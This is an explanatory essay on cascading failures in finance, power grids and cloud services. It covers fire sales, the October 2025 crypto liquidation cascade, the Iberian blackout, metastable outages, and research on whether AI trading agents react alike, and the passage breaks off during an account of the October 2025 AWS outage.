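Suppose three such banks hold the same asset and owe each other nothing. Each sells 19, so the first round of sales is three times as large as for a single bank and lowers the price by 1.5 percent. Each bank loses 1.2 on the 80 it kept and has to sell another 22.8. Those sales push the price down again and leave each bank with about 1.8 of its original equity of 5, even though each acted prudently by paying down debt after a loss.

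The outcome of forced selling depends on how far each sale moves the price. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, explains why sales tend to move prices most when prices are already falling. Market liquidity is the ease of selling an asset without moving its price, and funding liquidity is the ease with which traders can borrow to hold assets. Market liquidity depends on funding liquidity because the dealers and hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds) that buy what others are selling do so largely with borrowed money. When prices fall, these buyers lose equity and can buy less, so the next sale moves the price further.

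Lenders then force more selling by raising margins. A margin is the share of a purchase that the trader must cover with its own money, and a margin call is a demand to top it up. Lenders raise margins to be safe when prices swing, because they often can't tell whether the news is bad or buyers are merely scarce. Leverage of 20 corresponds to a margin of 5 percent. If lenders to the bank in the example had raised the margin to 8 percent after the first fall, its equity of 4 would have supported only 50 of assets, and it would have had to sell 49 instead of 19.

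### Losses through shared holdings

Researchers can estimate these losses from balance sheets. In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014) assume that every bank sells assets after a loss until it is back at its target leverage, and that these sales lower prices because there are few buyers. Other banks that own those assets then take losses. A bank does the most damage if it is large and highly leveraged and holds assets that other leveraged banks also hold.

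The three economists applied the model to European banks in 2010 and 2011, when investors doubted that several governments would repay their bonds. They applied an earlier version to data on American institutions from 2001 to 2010. In that version, Greenwood and colleagues concluded that policies aimed at the solvency of individual banks always work less well than policies aimed at the spillovers between them, because a bank can restore its own solvency by selling assets at the expense of everyone else.

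A fixed leverage target is a strong assumption, because it implies that banks sell after the smallest loss and buy after the smallest gain. Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, assume instead that banks sell only when a loss takes them past a limit. Suppose the limit is leverage of 25. After a 1 percent fall, the bank in the example has leverage of 24.75 and sells nothing. After a 2 percent fall, it has assets of 98 and equity of 3, so it must sell 23 to get back to the limit. A modest shock may therefore do no harm beyond the first loss, while one twice as large starts a fire sale. Cont and Schaanning point out that the two assumptions give substantially different estimates of losses. They also found that fire sales distribute losses unevenly across banks, in a pattern that a larger initial shock would not reproduce, so a regulator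 can't account for fire sales simply by making a stress test harsher.

Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, combined this model with a related one and ran it on the results of the 2018 stress test of EU banks. In the simulation, fire sales raised total losses by 69 percent. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how far prices would move in a panic, which nobody can check in calm markets. It may also leave out many of the sellers. The research firm Finadium describes a study of British banks, insurers and funds, which found that a stress simulation could severely understate losses if it ignored the assets these sectors hold in common. Banks selling to meet regulatory limits and funds selling to repay investors push down the prices of the same assets.

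### The crypto cascade of 10 October 2025

Crashes on cryptocurrency exchanges show forced selling unusually clearly because the exchanges sell within seconds under published rules, whereas banks take days to sell assets and rarely explain why. Much of the trading on these exchanges is in perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let traders bet on a coin's price without owning the coin. Chitra (2025) notes in *Autodeleveraging* that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times on these contracts, compared with 10 to 15 times for stock-index futures in Chicago.

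Chitra gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000. A price fall of 10 percent would use up the deposit, so the exchange might set its software to close the position automatically once the price has fallen 9 percent. If the software can sell before the fall reaches 10 percent, only the trader loses money. If the price drops 12 percent before the software can sell, the loss is $1,200, and somebody else must cover the $200 that exceeds the deposit.

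*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) describes the forced selling triggered by an unscheduled announcement on 10 October 2025 of 100 percent American tariffs on Chinese imports. Prices fell by a few percent, which took highly leveraged positions past the thresholds at which exchanges sold them automatically. Those sales pushed prices down to the next set of thresholds. Within a few hours the exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, roughly ten times as much as in any earlier episode.

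The exchange Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so Garcia Seuma could follow the cascade there minute by minute in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026). The steepest fall began around 20:50 UTC. In the worst minute, 21:19, Hyperliquid force-sold $641 million of positions, but only $64 million reached the open market. The exchange's backstop reserve fund took over the rest.

When the reserves can't cover the losses either, an exchange uses auto-deleveraging, closing the positions of winning traders. This passes the loss to them without another sale on the open market. By Chitra's count, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra also estimates that the exchange's formula took $45–52 million more from the winners than it needed to cover the shortfall. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the closures came in three waves, the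 first mostly in thinly traded coins and the third in the largest ones. Bitcoin, ether and solana fell by roughly 10 to 20 percent that day, and several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value.

Garcia Seuma found that each dollar of forced selling on Hyperliquid set off only 10 to 20 cents of further forced selling there, less than the 40 cents in the first round of the bank example. Of the $733 million of forced sales that reached Hyperliquid's open market, 88 percent came in the first half hour. Most of the damage on this exchange therefore came from one large shock that hit many thresholds almost at once, rather than from a long chain reaction.

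That finding may not hold for the market as a whole. Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63 percent of the forced selling, which kept those sales from moving the price. Exchanges also follow each other's prices, so a forced sale on Binance, the largest exchange, could push Hyperliquid traders past their thresholds. Measurements within one exchange would miss this effect. Garcia Seuma acknowledges both points. The data do support Brunnermeier and Pedersen on market liquidity. For six major coins on Hyperliquid, the cost of making a quick trade rose on average between three- and ninefold during the cascade.

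### The Flash Crash and the gilt crisis

On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 9 percent below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimate that this episode, known as the Flash Crash, briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in value. The federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced it to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures for a mutual fund company. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Buy orders for the futures shrank to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The futures stopped falling when the exchange paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time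 to return.

In September 2022, the prices of gilts (British government bonds) fell very quickly after the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Many pension schemes held gilts through funds that borrowed against the bonds to buy more of them. As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise it, and prices fell again. The pension schemes were not going broke, because the rise in interest rates that lowered gilt prices also reduced the present value of the pensions they had promised. But many couldn't get cash to the funds within a few days, so a short pause in trading would not have ended the crisis.

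The Bank of England stopped the spiral on 28 September by promising to buy long-dated gilts for a little over two weeks. It was ready to spend up to £65 billion and spent about £19 billion. Sellers no longer depended on frightened traders to buy their gilts, and the funds had time to raise money and reduce their borrowing. The crypto exchanges had reserve funds in 2025, but no buyer with unlimited money backed them.

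Leverage of this kind is still common. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes how hedge funds cutting their borrowing deepened the fall in AI-related shares after the American midterm elections in November 2026, and probably added to a fall in French government bonds. In South Korea, the selling came from exchange-traded funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return. A fund that promises double the return and has 100 of investors' money holds 200 of shares. If shares fall 5 percent, its assets fall to 190 and its equity to 90, so it must sell 10 to get back to double. These funds sell after every fall, whatever their managers think of the price. The FSB (2026) had warned in an August letter that leverage in share markets could amplify a future correction. Little of the trouble spread to other markets in any of the three cases.

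### Do trading systems built on similar AI models sell alike?

In the spirals above, many sellers followed the same rule. Regulators worry that traders could end up following the same rule without choosing it if they all use the same few large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

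In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to a gap between the asset's price and its true value, and found that the remaining parts still moved together, more closely among the more capable models. Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference, so a firm that switches to a rival's model may not gain much independence.

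Basic statistics explains why this matters. If *N* traders make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1 − ρ)/*N* + σ²ρ

The first term disappears as the number of traders grows, but the second remains. In these experiments the second term was about 0.010, nearly half the variance of a single model's errors (0.021).

Correlated trading can still be good for a market. Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with random traders and told the models the asset's true value. Prices followed that value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The AI traders sold when they should have bought, and the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. This was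 a harsh test, because the false reports were unanimous and never stopped, and human traders might have done badly too.

Other experiments look more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, used AI models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded on a private hint while watching other people's trades. The professionals ignored their own hint because of others' trades in about 20 percent of decisions, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the AI models. When the models did ignore their hint, they traded against the crowd. With extra instructions on how to maximise profit, they followed others when that was profitable, though not readily. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that AI traders kept prices near true value and produced smaller bubbles than people do, but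 varied less in their strategies.

These results are compatible because Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy other traders, and Ross and colleagues tested whether models react alike to the same information. Models that do not copy each other can still all sell on the same headline. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, three recent models each sold an entire position after reading one fake headline. In their simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way caused a crash in every run. Without fake news, 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and hard loss limits that operated independently of the model removed both effects. People also fall for hoaxes, as when a fake press release in 2000 cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

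Automated traders also make markets more liquid on ordinary days. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 automation of its price quotes and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks. But automated traders may stop buying in a crisis, as many did in the Flash Crash. In November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that AI agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

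Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets, and none that had recorded coordination between firms. In June, the BIS started *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank. The project will use simulations to compare AI portfolio managers with rule-based ones and see when their decisions converge.

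## How blackouts spread through power grids and the networks tied to them

Grid engineers can work from physical laws, which Vespignani noted that forecasters of social systems lack, and utilities keep records of their outages. Cascades should therefore be easier to anticipate in a power grid than in a market.

### What happens when a line fails

Electricity takes every available route at once, and more of it flows along routes with lower impedance (opposition to current). Suppose a power plant at A supplies 300 megawatts (MW) to a city at C. One line runs directly from A to C, another runs from A to a town at B, and a third runs from B to C. If the three lines are identical, the route through B has twice the impedance and carries half as much power. So 200 MW flows directly and 100 MW flows through B.

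If the direct line fails, all 300 MW goes through B almost instantly, and the load on each of the other two lines triples. If each line can carry 250 MW, the grid was well within its limits before the failure, but both remaining lines are now overloaded. An overloaded line heats up and sags until it touches a tree, or a relay (an automatic switch that protects equipment) disconnects it, and the city loses power.

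Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working after losing any one of them. In the example, the rule limits them to sending 250 MW from A to C, although the intact grid could carry 375 MW.

The rule covers one failure at a time, and operators need some minutes after each failure to make the grid safe against the next. Operators in the Czech Republic didn't have that time on 4 July 2025. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt (kV) line. A couple of minutes later a power station unexpectedly cut its output, and the power flowing in to replace it overloaded other lines. One of them disconnected, followed by the area's two remaining connections, which left the area isolated with too little generation to keep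 running.

Real grids have thousands of parallel routes, so a failure can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away without changing the load on a dead-end branch next to the failure.

### Simple load models and real power flow

Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002) presents the best-known simple model of such cascades. Every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of paths that run through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the spare margin. When a node fails, the shortest paths change. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats. In a network with a few heavily loaded hubs, losing a single hub can bring down much of the system, while losing an ordinary node usually has little effect.

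Witthaut and Timme (2015), in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, applied the same rule to lines instead of nodes and found that failures jumped to distant parts of the network. In the triangle of A, B and C, each line at first carries only the traffic between its two ends. If one line fails, the load on the other two doubles, and both fail unless α is at least 1.

The model captures the jumps but gets much else wrong. Electricity doesn't follow the shortest path, power stations don't supply every point on the grid equally, and lines don't all have the same spare margin. In 2010, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack compared layout-based measures of a grid's vulnerability with power-flow simulations and concluded that relying on layout alone can be misleading.

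Engineers solve the power-flow equations, which balance the power entering and leaving every connection point (called a bus). Most cascade studies use a simplified version called the DC approximation, in which the flow on a line is the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance (the main part of its impedance). After each failure, the computer solves the equations again and disconnects any overloaded line. The DC approximation leaves out changes in voltage magnitude, which played a major part in Spain's 2025 blackout.

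### Two networks that disable each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this mutual dependence in *Nature* in 2010. In their model, as described in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), each node in one network depends on one node in the other and fails if that node fails. A node also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected cluster in its own network.

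Suppose a storm destroys some power stations at random. The communication nodes that depend on them fail, which breaks the communication network into pieces, and the nodes outside the largest piece fail as well. The power stations those nodes controlled then stop, which breaks up the grid further. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until no new ones occur.

If both networks are random with an average of *k* links per node, and a share *p* of the power stations survives the storm, the share *P* of nodes still working at the end satisfies

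*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and loses its large working cluster only when 75 percent of the nodes are gone. In two coupled networks, destroying 30 percent of the power stations leaves about 56 percent of the nodes working and destroying 38 percent leaves about 37 percent, but destroying 39 percent leaves none.

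Hubs protect a single network from random failures but make coupled networks more vulnerable. *Spatial Networks* (2010) notes that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the model with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003, using maps of the Italian grid and the Internet. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) shows the simulated cascade moving step by step between the two networks. The European grid operators who investigated the real blackout attributed it to ordinary physical causes. A line in Switzerland arced to a tree, and a second Swiss line overloaded about 25 minutes later. Italy then lost its connections to the rest of Europe and could not balance supply and demand on its own. The Italian blackout is therefore poor evidence that grids and control networks cause each other to fail.

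The one-to-one dependence is also unrealistic. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010) points out that a communication station can usually draw on several power stations and works as long as one of them supplies it. Many communication stations also have batteries, and losing contact with a control room doesn't immediately stop a power station. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) used data on Italy's actual networks and found them robust to total failure, although parts were very vulnerable.

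In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues simulated a grid with realistic power flows and let its operators use the communication network to limit a cascade. Closer coupling between the two networks made the grid safer in all but the most extreme case. The abrupt collapse is a correct result about the model that produced it, but I doubt that it describes any existing power system.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

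At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The panel's presentation of its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the event the first European blackout driven by overvoltage.

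Reactive power does no useful work, but the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines depend on it. A surplus raises voltage, which power plants can hold down by absorbing the excess. Long lines that carry little power produce more reactive power than they use, so voltage tends to rise when a grid is lightly loaded.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in Iberia, 0.63 times per second |
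| 12:19–12:22 | Large parts of the European grid swing against each other, 0.2 times per second |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain cut output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
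| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that operators reconnected 11 lines and that this remedy worsened the overvoltage. More lines were now in service, each carrying less power. Voltage had also dipped at times during the swings, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had to switch the reactors back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected.

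Spain's rules made the problem worse by requiring renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. When they cut output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) less. The grid lost another 165 MVAr of absorption when the Granada transformer disconnected. Voltage rose further and triggered protective relays at other plants, and their disconnection raised it again.

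The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada failure. The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. The defences disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which does nothing to stop a rise in voltage and can add to it. The panel's simulations indicate that extra spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with Europe. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

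### Which warning signs were visible

Voltage had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30 a.m., two hours before the collapse, and the two episodes of oscillation came in the last half hour. None of this was alarming by official standards. According to the section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the oscillations crossed no threshold on the European scale for grid incidents. Even the voltage spike during the collapse did not count as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

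According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish operator ran a security check on the morning of the blackout and concluded that it did not need to replace a generating unit in Andalusia for the rest of the day. The unit had become unavailable the evening before, and a replacement had covered for it overnight. When the transformer at Granada disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which was within the normal range. The relay was responding to overvoltage elsewhere in the plant's equipment, which the operator's usual measurements did not show.

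*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) concludes that the exact path of the blackout would have been hard to predict, but that its mechanism was not. It lists the weaknesses that the panel identified as present beforehand. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, against 420 kV in most of Europe, and some generators could legally disconnect at 435 kV, so the margin could be zero. Several conventional plants matched the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, and nobody monitored this in real time.

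I think that is right, though we should be careful about hindsight. The same weaknesses existed on many other days without a blackout, and Gouverneur describes solar and wind output as typical of a spring day. An alarm based on these weaknesses would have sounded for months. It would still have been worth heeding, because the panel found the causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, and the report on that incident had already recommended better voltage support.

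### What outage records can forecast

Records of past blackouts give a fairly reliable estimate of how often large ones occur. Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar examined North American blackouts from 1984 to 2006 and found strong evidence that their sizes follow a power law. They also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent. Planners can use these estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention, but not to predict whether a blackout will happen on a particular day.

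Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer, has used a branching process to analyze the records. In this model, each failure causes an average of λ further failures in the next round. When λ is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − λ) failures in total, counting itself, which is two if λ is 0.5 and ten if λ is 0.9. At λ = 1, the probability that a cascade exceeds a given size follows a power law with an exponent of one half, and the average size is infinite.

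Estimating λ requires only a list of outages and their times. Dobson assigns outages to the same cascade if they occur less than an hour apart, and to the same round if they occur within about a minute of each other. Suppose a utility's records contain 1,000 outages in first rounds, 200 in second rounds, 60 in third rounds, 20 in fourth rounds and none after that. Of these 1,280 outages, 280 were caused by earlier ones, so λ is about 280/1,280, or 0.22. Because small cascades are common, a utility can use this method to estimate the risk of a large one without waiting for it to happen.

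In this example λ rises from 0.2 after the first round to 0.33 after the third. Dobson found a similar rise in real records, which fits Helbing's argument that large cascades are more likely to keep growing. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) reports a heavy-tailed distribution in a utility's outage data and uses it to derive a measure of how readily outages spread. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses the same kind of records to trace where failures spread on the network.

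Counting only line outages can make a grid look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) also counted lost customer demand and isolated buses in simulated cascades, and found the system closer to the critical point than it appeared from line outages alone. A single estimate of λ, the average number of further outages each outage causes, also averages over calm and stormy days, so it may be far from the true risk on a given day.

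A branching process predicts how many lines will fail but not which ones. In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015), Hines, Dobson and Pooya Rezaei addressed this by simulating many cascades and recording which failures tended to follow which. They used the results to build an influence graph, in which an arrow from one line to another means that the first line's failure makes the second's more likely in the next round. Lines that are far apart on the ground can be neighbours in this graph. On a test grid with 2,896 branches, the influence graph reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes from the full simulation. Engineers can also use it to identify which lines to strengthen first.

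### The few lines that keep failing

*Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on which lines are dangerous. It uses confidential data on the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 lines, for 46 combinations of year, season and level of demand between 2008 and 2013. Each simulation removed three lines at random, either from anywhere in the Texas or Western grid or from a single region of the Eastern grid. It then solved the power flow, let overloaded lines heat up, disconnected the next line to overheat, and repeated these steps until the cascade stopped. The distribution of simulated cascade sizes matched outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a large utility in the American Northwest.

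Only 10.8 percent of the connections in the network ever overheated in any simulation, and about 2 percent of them accounted for 85 percent of these failures. Far fewer lines were vulnerable under any one set of conditions, averaging 48 out of 7,637, or 0.6 percent, in Texas. Lines that went dead because other failures had cut them off from a supply outnumbered the overheated lines by almost four to one.

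Dead-end branches hardly ever overheated, since no other line's power could be rerouted through them. The vulnerable lines were mostly in the densely connected core, which has many parallel routes. Cascades often travelled far from their starting point but usually stayed in the same region. Cascades that cut off at least 300 MW of demand tended to start closer to a vulnerable line than smaller ones did. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same three researchers, also identified groups of lines that tend to fail together.

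Texas had 2.9 times as many lines that were vulnerable under more than one set of conditions as chance would produce, so strengthening lines that have overheated before is a sensible policy for a utility with a limited budget. It might also shift the danger to other lines, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The study is less useful for predicting when a blackout will happen. Average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between conditions, so the same three failures might have no effect in April and cause a major blackout in August.

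### Learned models of grid cascades

Full simulations are slow, and the number of possible combinations of failures is enormous, so several recent studies train neural networks on simulated cascades to predict outcomes faster. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) builds the laws of electric circuits into a neural network that predicts which lines will trip and how much demand will go unserved. On a standard test grid with 118 buses, it scored 0.991 out of 1 at identifying the lines that trip.

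In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) came closer to a real warning by predicting a cascade's final size from its first four steps. Their system combined a language model with a neural network trained on the grid's layout, and sorted cascades into four size categories, from small to very large. After training on 30,000 simulated cascades per grid, it scored 0.94 on a grid with 118 buses and 0.92 on one with 300, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

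A model trained only on the smaller grid classified 72 percent of cascades correctly on the larger one, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common category. A little extra training on the larger grid raised its accuracy to 83 percent. Some of what the model learned therefore applied to both grids, but its errors on the unfamiliar grid are a concern because grids change whenever a utility adds or retires a line.

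*Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (Zhou, Li and Lu, 2026) addresses this problem for the easier task of ranking lines by vulnerability. Its model uses only the order in which lines failed, with no details specific to one grid. On unfamiliar grids, it consistently found more of the vulnerable lines than standard measures based on the grid's structure or electrical properties.

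Most of these simulations assume that a line always trips once its load exceeds its limit. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) instead gives each line a probability of tripping that rises as the line nears its limit. In tests on a 39-bus grid, the danger depended strongly on the cascade's path as well as on the first outage. A forecast based only on the first outage should therefore give a range of probabilities.

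A more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues, like Biswas and Naeini, trained their models on cascades of overloaded lines. The Iberian cascade spread through rising voltage, so even a perfect version of either model would have given no warning of it. High scores on simulated data show that a model has learned the simulator, which includes only the kinds of failure its makers thought of.

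After the blackout, Albustami and Taha built a method that checks for overvoltage. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting, it calculates whether voltage at any other plant would rise enough to trigger its relay. In 185 events on four test grids, it flagged all 55 that caused further disconnections and raised five false alarms. In a simulated grid of 2,000 buses under conditions like those in Spain, it flagged 46 of 74 possible events before they happened, including a sudden cut in renewable output like the one that preceded the real blackout.

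Albustami and Taha designed the method with this blackout in mind and tested it only on simulations, so it has not yet been tested out of sample on a real grid. It also needs data that operators often lack. With only the voltages on the transmission grid, it could not assess 98 percent of the plants, because the relays respond to the voltage inside each plant.

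## Outages in shared cloud services and software

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software from their own data centres, so that a bank or a shop does not have to run its own. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Customers usually get better engineering than they could afford alone, but a single outage can stop thousands of them from working at once.

In some outages, a shared dependency breaks, everyone who relies on it stops at once, and they start again once it is repaired. In others, called metastable failures, the service stays down after the original fault is gone because the extra work the fault created keeps it overloaded.

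### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting intrusions, and they began to crash. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input values the file required and the 20 that Falcon supplied. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory out of bounds. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed with it, and often crashed again on restarting.

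The mismatch had existed for months, but tests had not caught it because earlier files accepted any value in the last position, so the program never tried to read that value. CrowdStrike also sent this type of file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them by hand in a recovery mode and delete the file. About 99 percent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

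No crashed computer caused another to crash, and each one worked again as soon as a technician deleted the file, even if the others were still down.

### Services that stay down after the fault clears

Nathan Bronson and colleagues drew on years of running large systems to describe metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Engineers already knew particular cases under names such as retry storm and death spiral. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues distinguish three conditions. A service is stable if it recovers by itself from a temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it copes with its normal load but a temporary overload could tip it into the third condition, in which it is permanently overloaded and does almost no useful work.

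Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its customers normally send 700. Each customer's program waits one second for an answer before trying again, up to three attempts in all. If a fault stops the service, every program makes all three attempts, and the load rises to 2,100 requests a second.

When the fault clears, the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but 2,100 are arriving and a queue has built up. The service works through the queue in order. By the time it reaches a request, the program that sent it has stopped waiting and has either tried again or given up, so the answer is useless. The service therefore stays down even though the fault is gone. A two-second outage is enough to cause this if the service never drops requests from its queue.

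If demand is 300 requests a second, the same fault raises the load to only 900. The queue then shrinks by 100 requests a second. About nine minutes after a one-minute outage, answers arrive on time again, the retries stop and the load falls back to 300. The service recovers by itself if demand is below its capacity divided by the number of attempts, here 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second.

Charapko (2024) notes that operators can end the failure by cutting demand below such a threshold. In this example, they would have to turn away more than half the customers temporarily. Stopping the retries also works, because the 700 original requests are within the capacity of 1,000. A standing limit of one retry for every ten original requests would have held the load to 770 and prevented the failure.

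Operators could also buy enough machines to stay stable, but they would then need capacity for 2,100 requests a second to serve 700, and most of it would sit idle. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much cheaper.

Retries multiply when one service calls another. If a request passes through three services and each tries its own call three times, the system behind the last one can receive 27 requests for every original. Feedback loops can also form without retries. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache answers 90 percent of requests, the pair can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, which may be too overloaded to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

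Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and about 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Organisations publish reports mainly on their worst incidents, so the sample cannot show how common metastable failures are. The researchers also had to use their own judgement where a report was vague.

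Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, uses traces from real programs in *Animations for System Builders* (2026) to argue that well-tested software can behave this way, which some engineers had doubted. The database Postgres easily handled 20 queries a second until a burst of queries took up the memory it had been using to cache data. It then had to read from disk, so each query took longer and held its memory longer. In etcd, a widely used program for coordinating servers, a burst of writes made some machines look unavailable, which set off a surge of repeated requests.

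The servers that run AI models can fail in the same way. In an experiment in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a burst of calls overloaded one. Demand then fell to 60 percent of capacity, but the server did not recover during the remaining 12 minutes of the test, because retries kept refilling its queue.

### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 started with a broken shared dependency and then became metastable, meaning that it continued after the original fault was fixed. In its public summary, Amazon traced the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, in its Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB's address through DNS, the internet's directory. Two copies of the program that maintains DynamoDB's DNS entries were running at the same time. One was unusually slow and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. The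 other then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB's main entry in the region with no addresses.

DynamoDB's addresses were lost at 06:48 UTC. Engineers restored them by 09:25, and DynamoDB was working normally by 09:40, but the trouble had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2 has a manager program that keeps a lease on every physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage the leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

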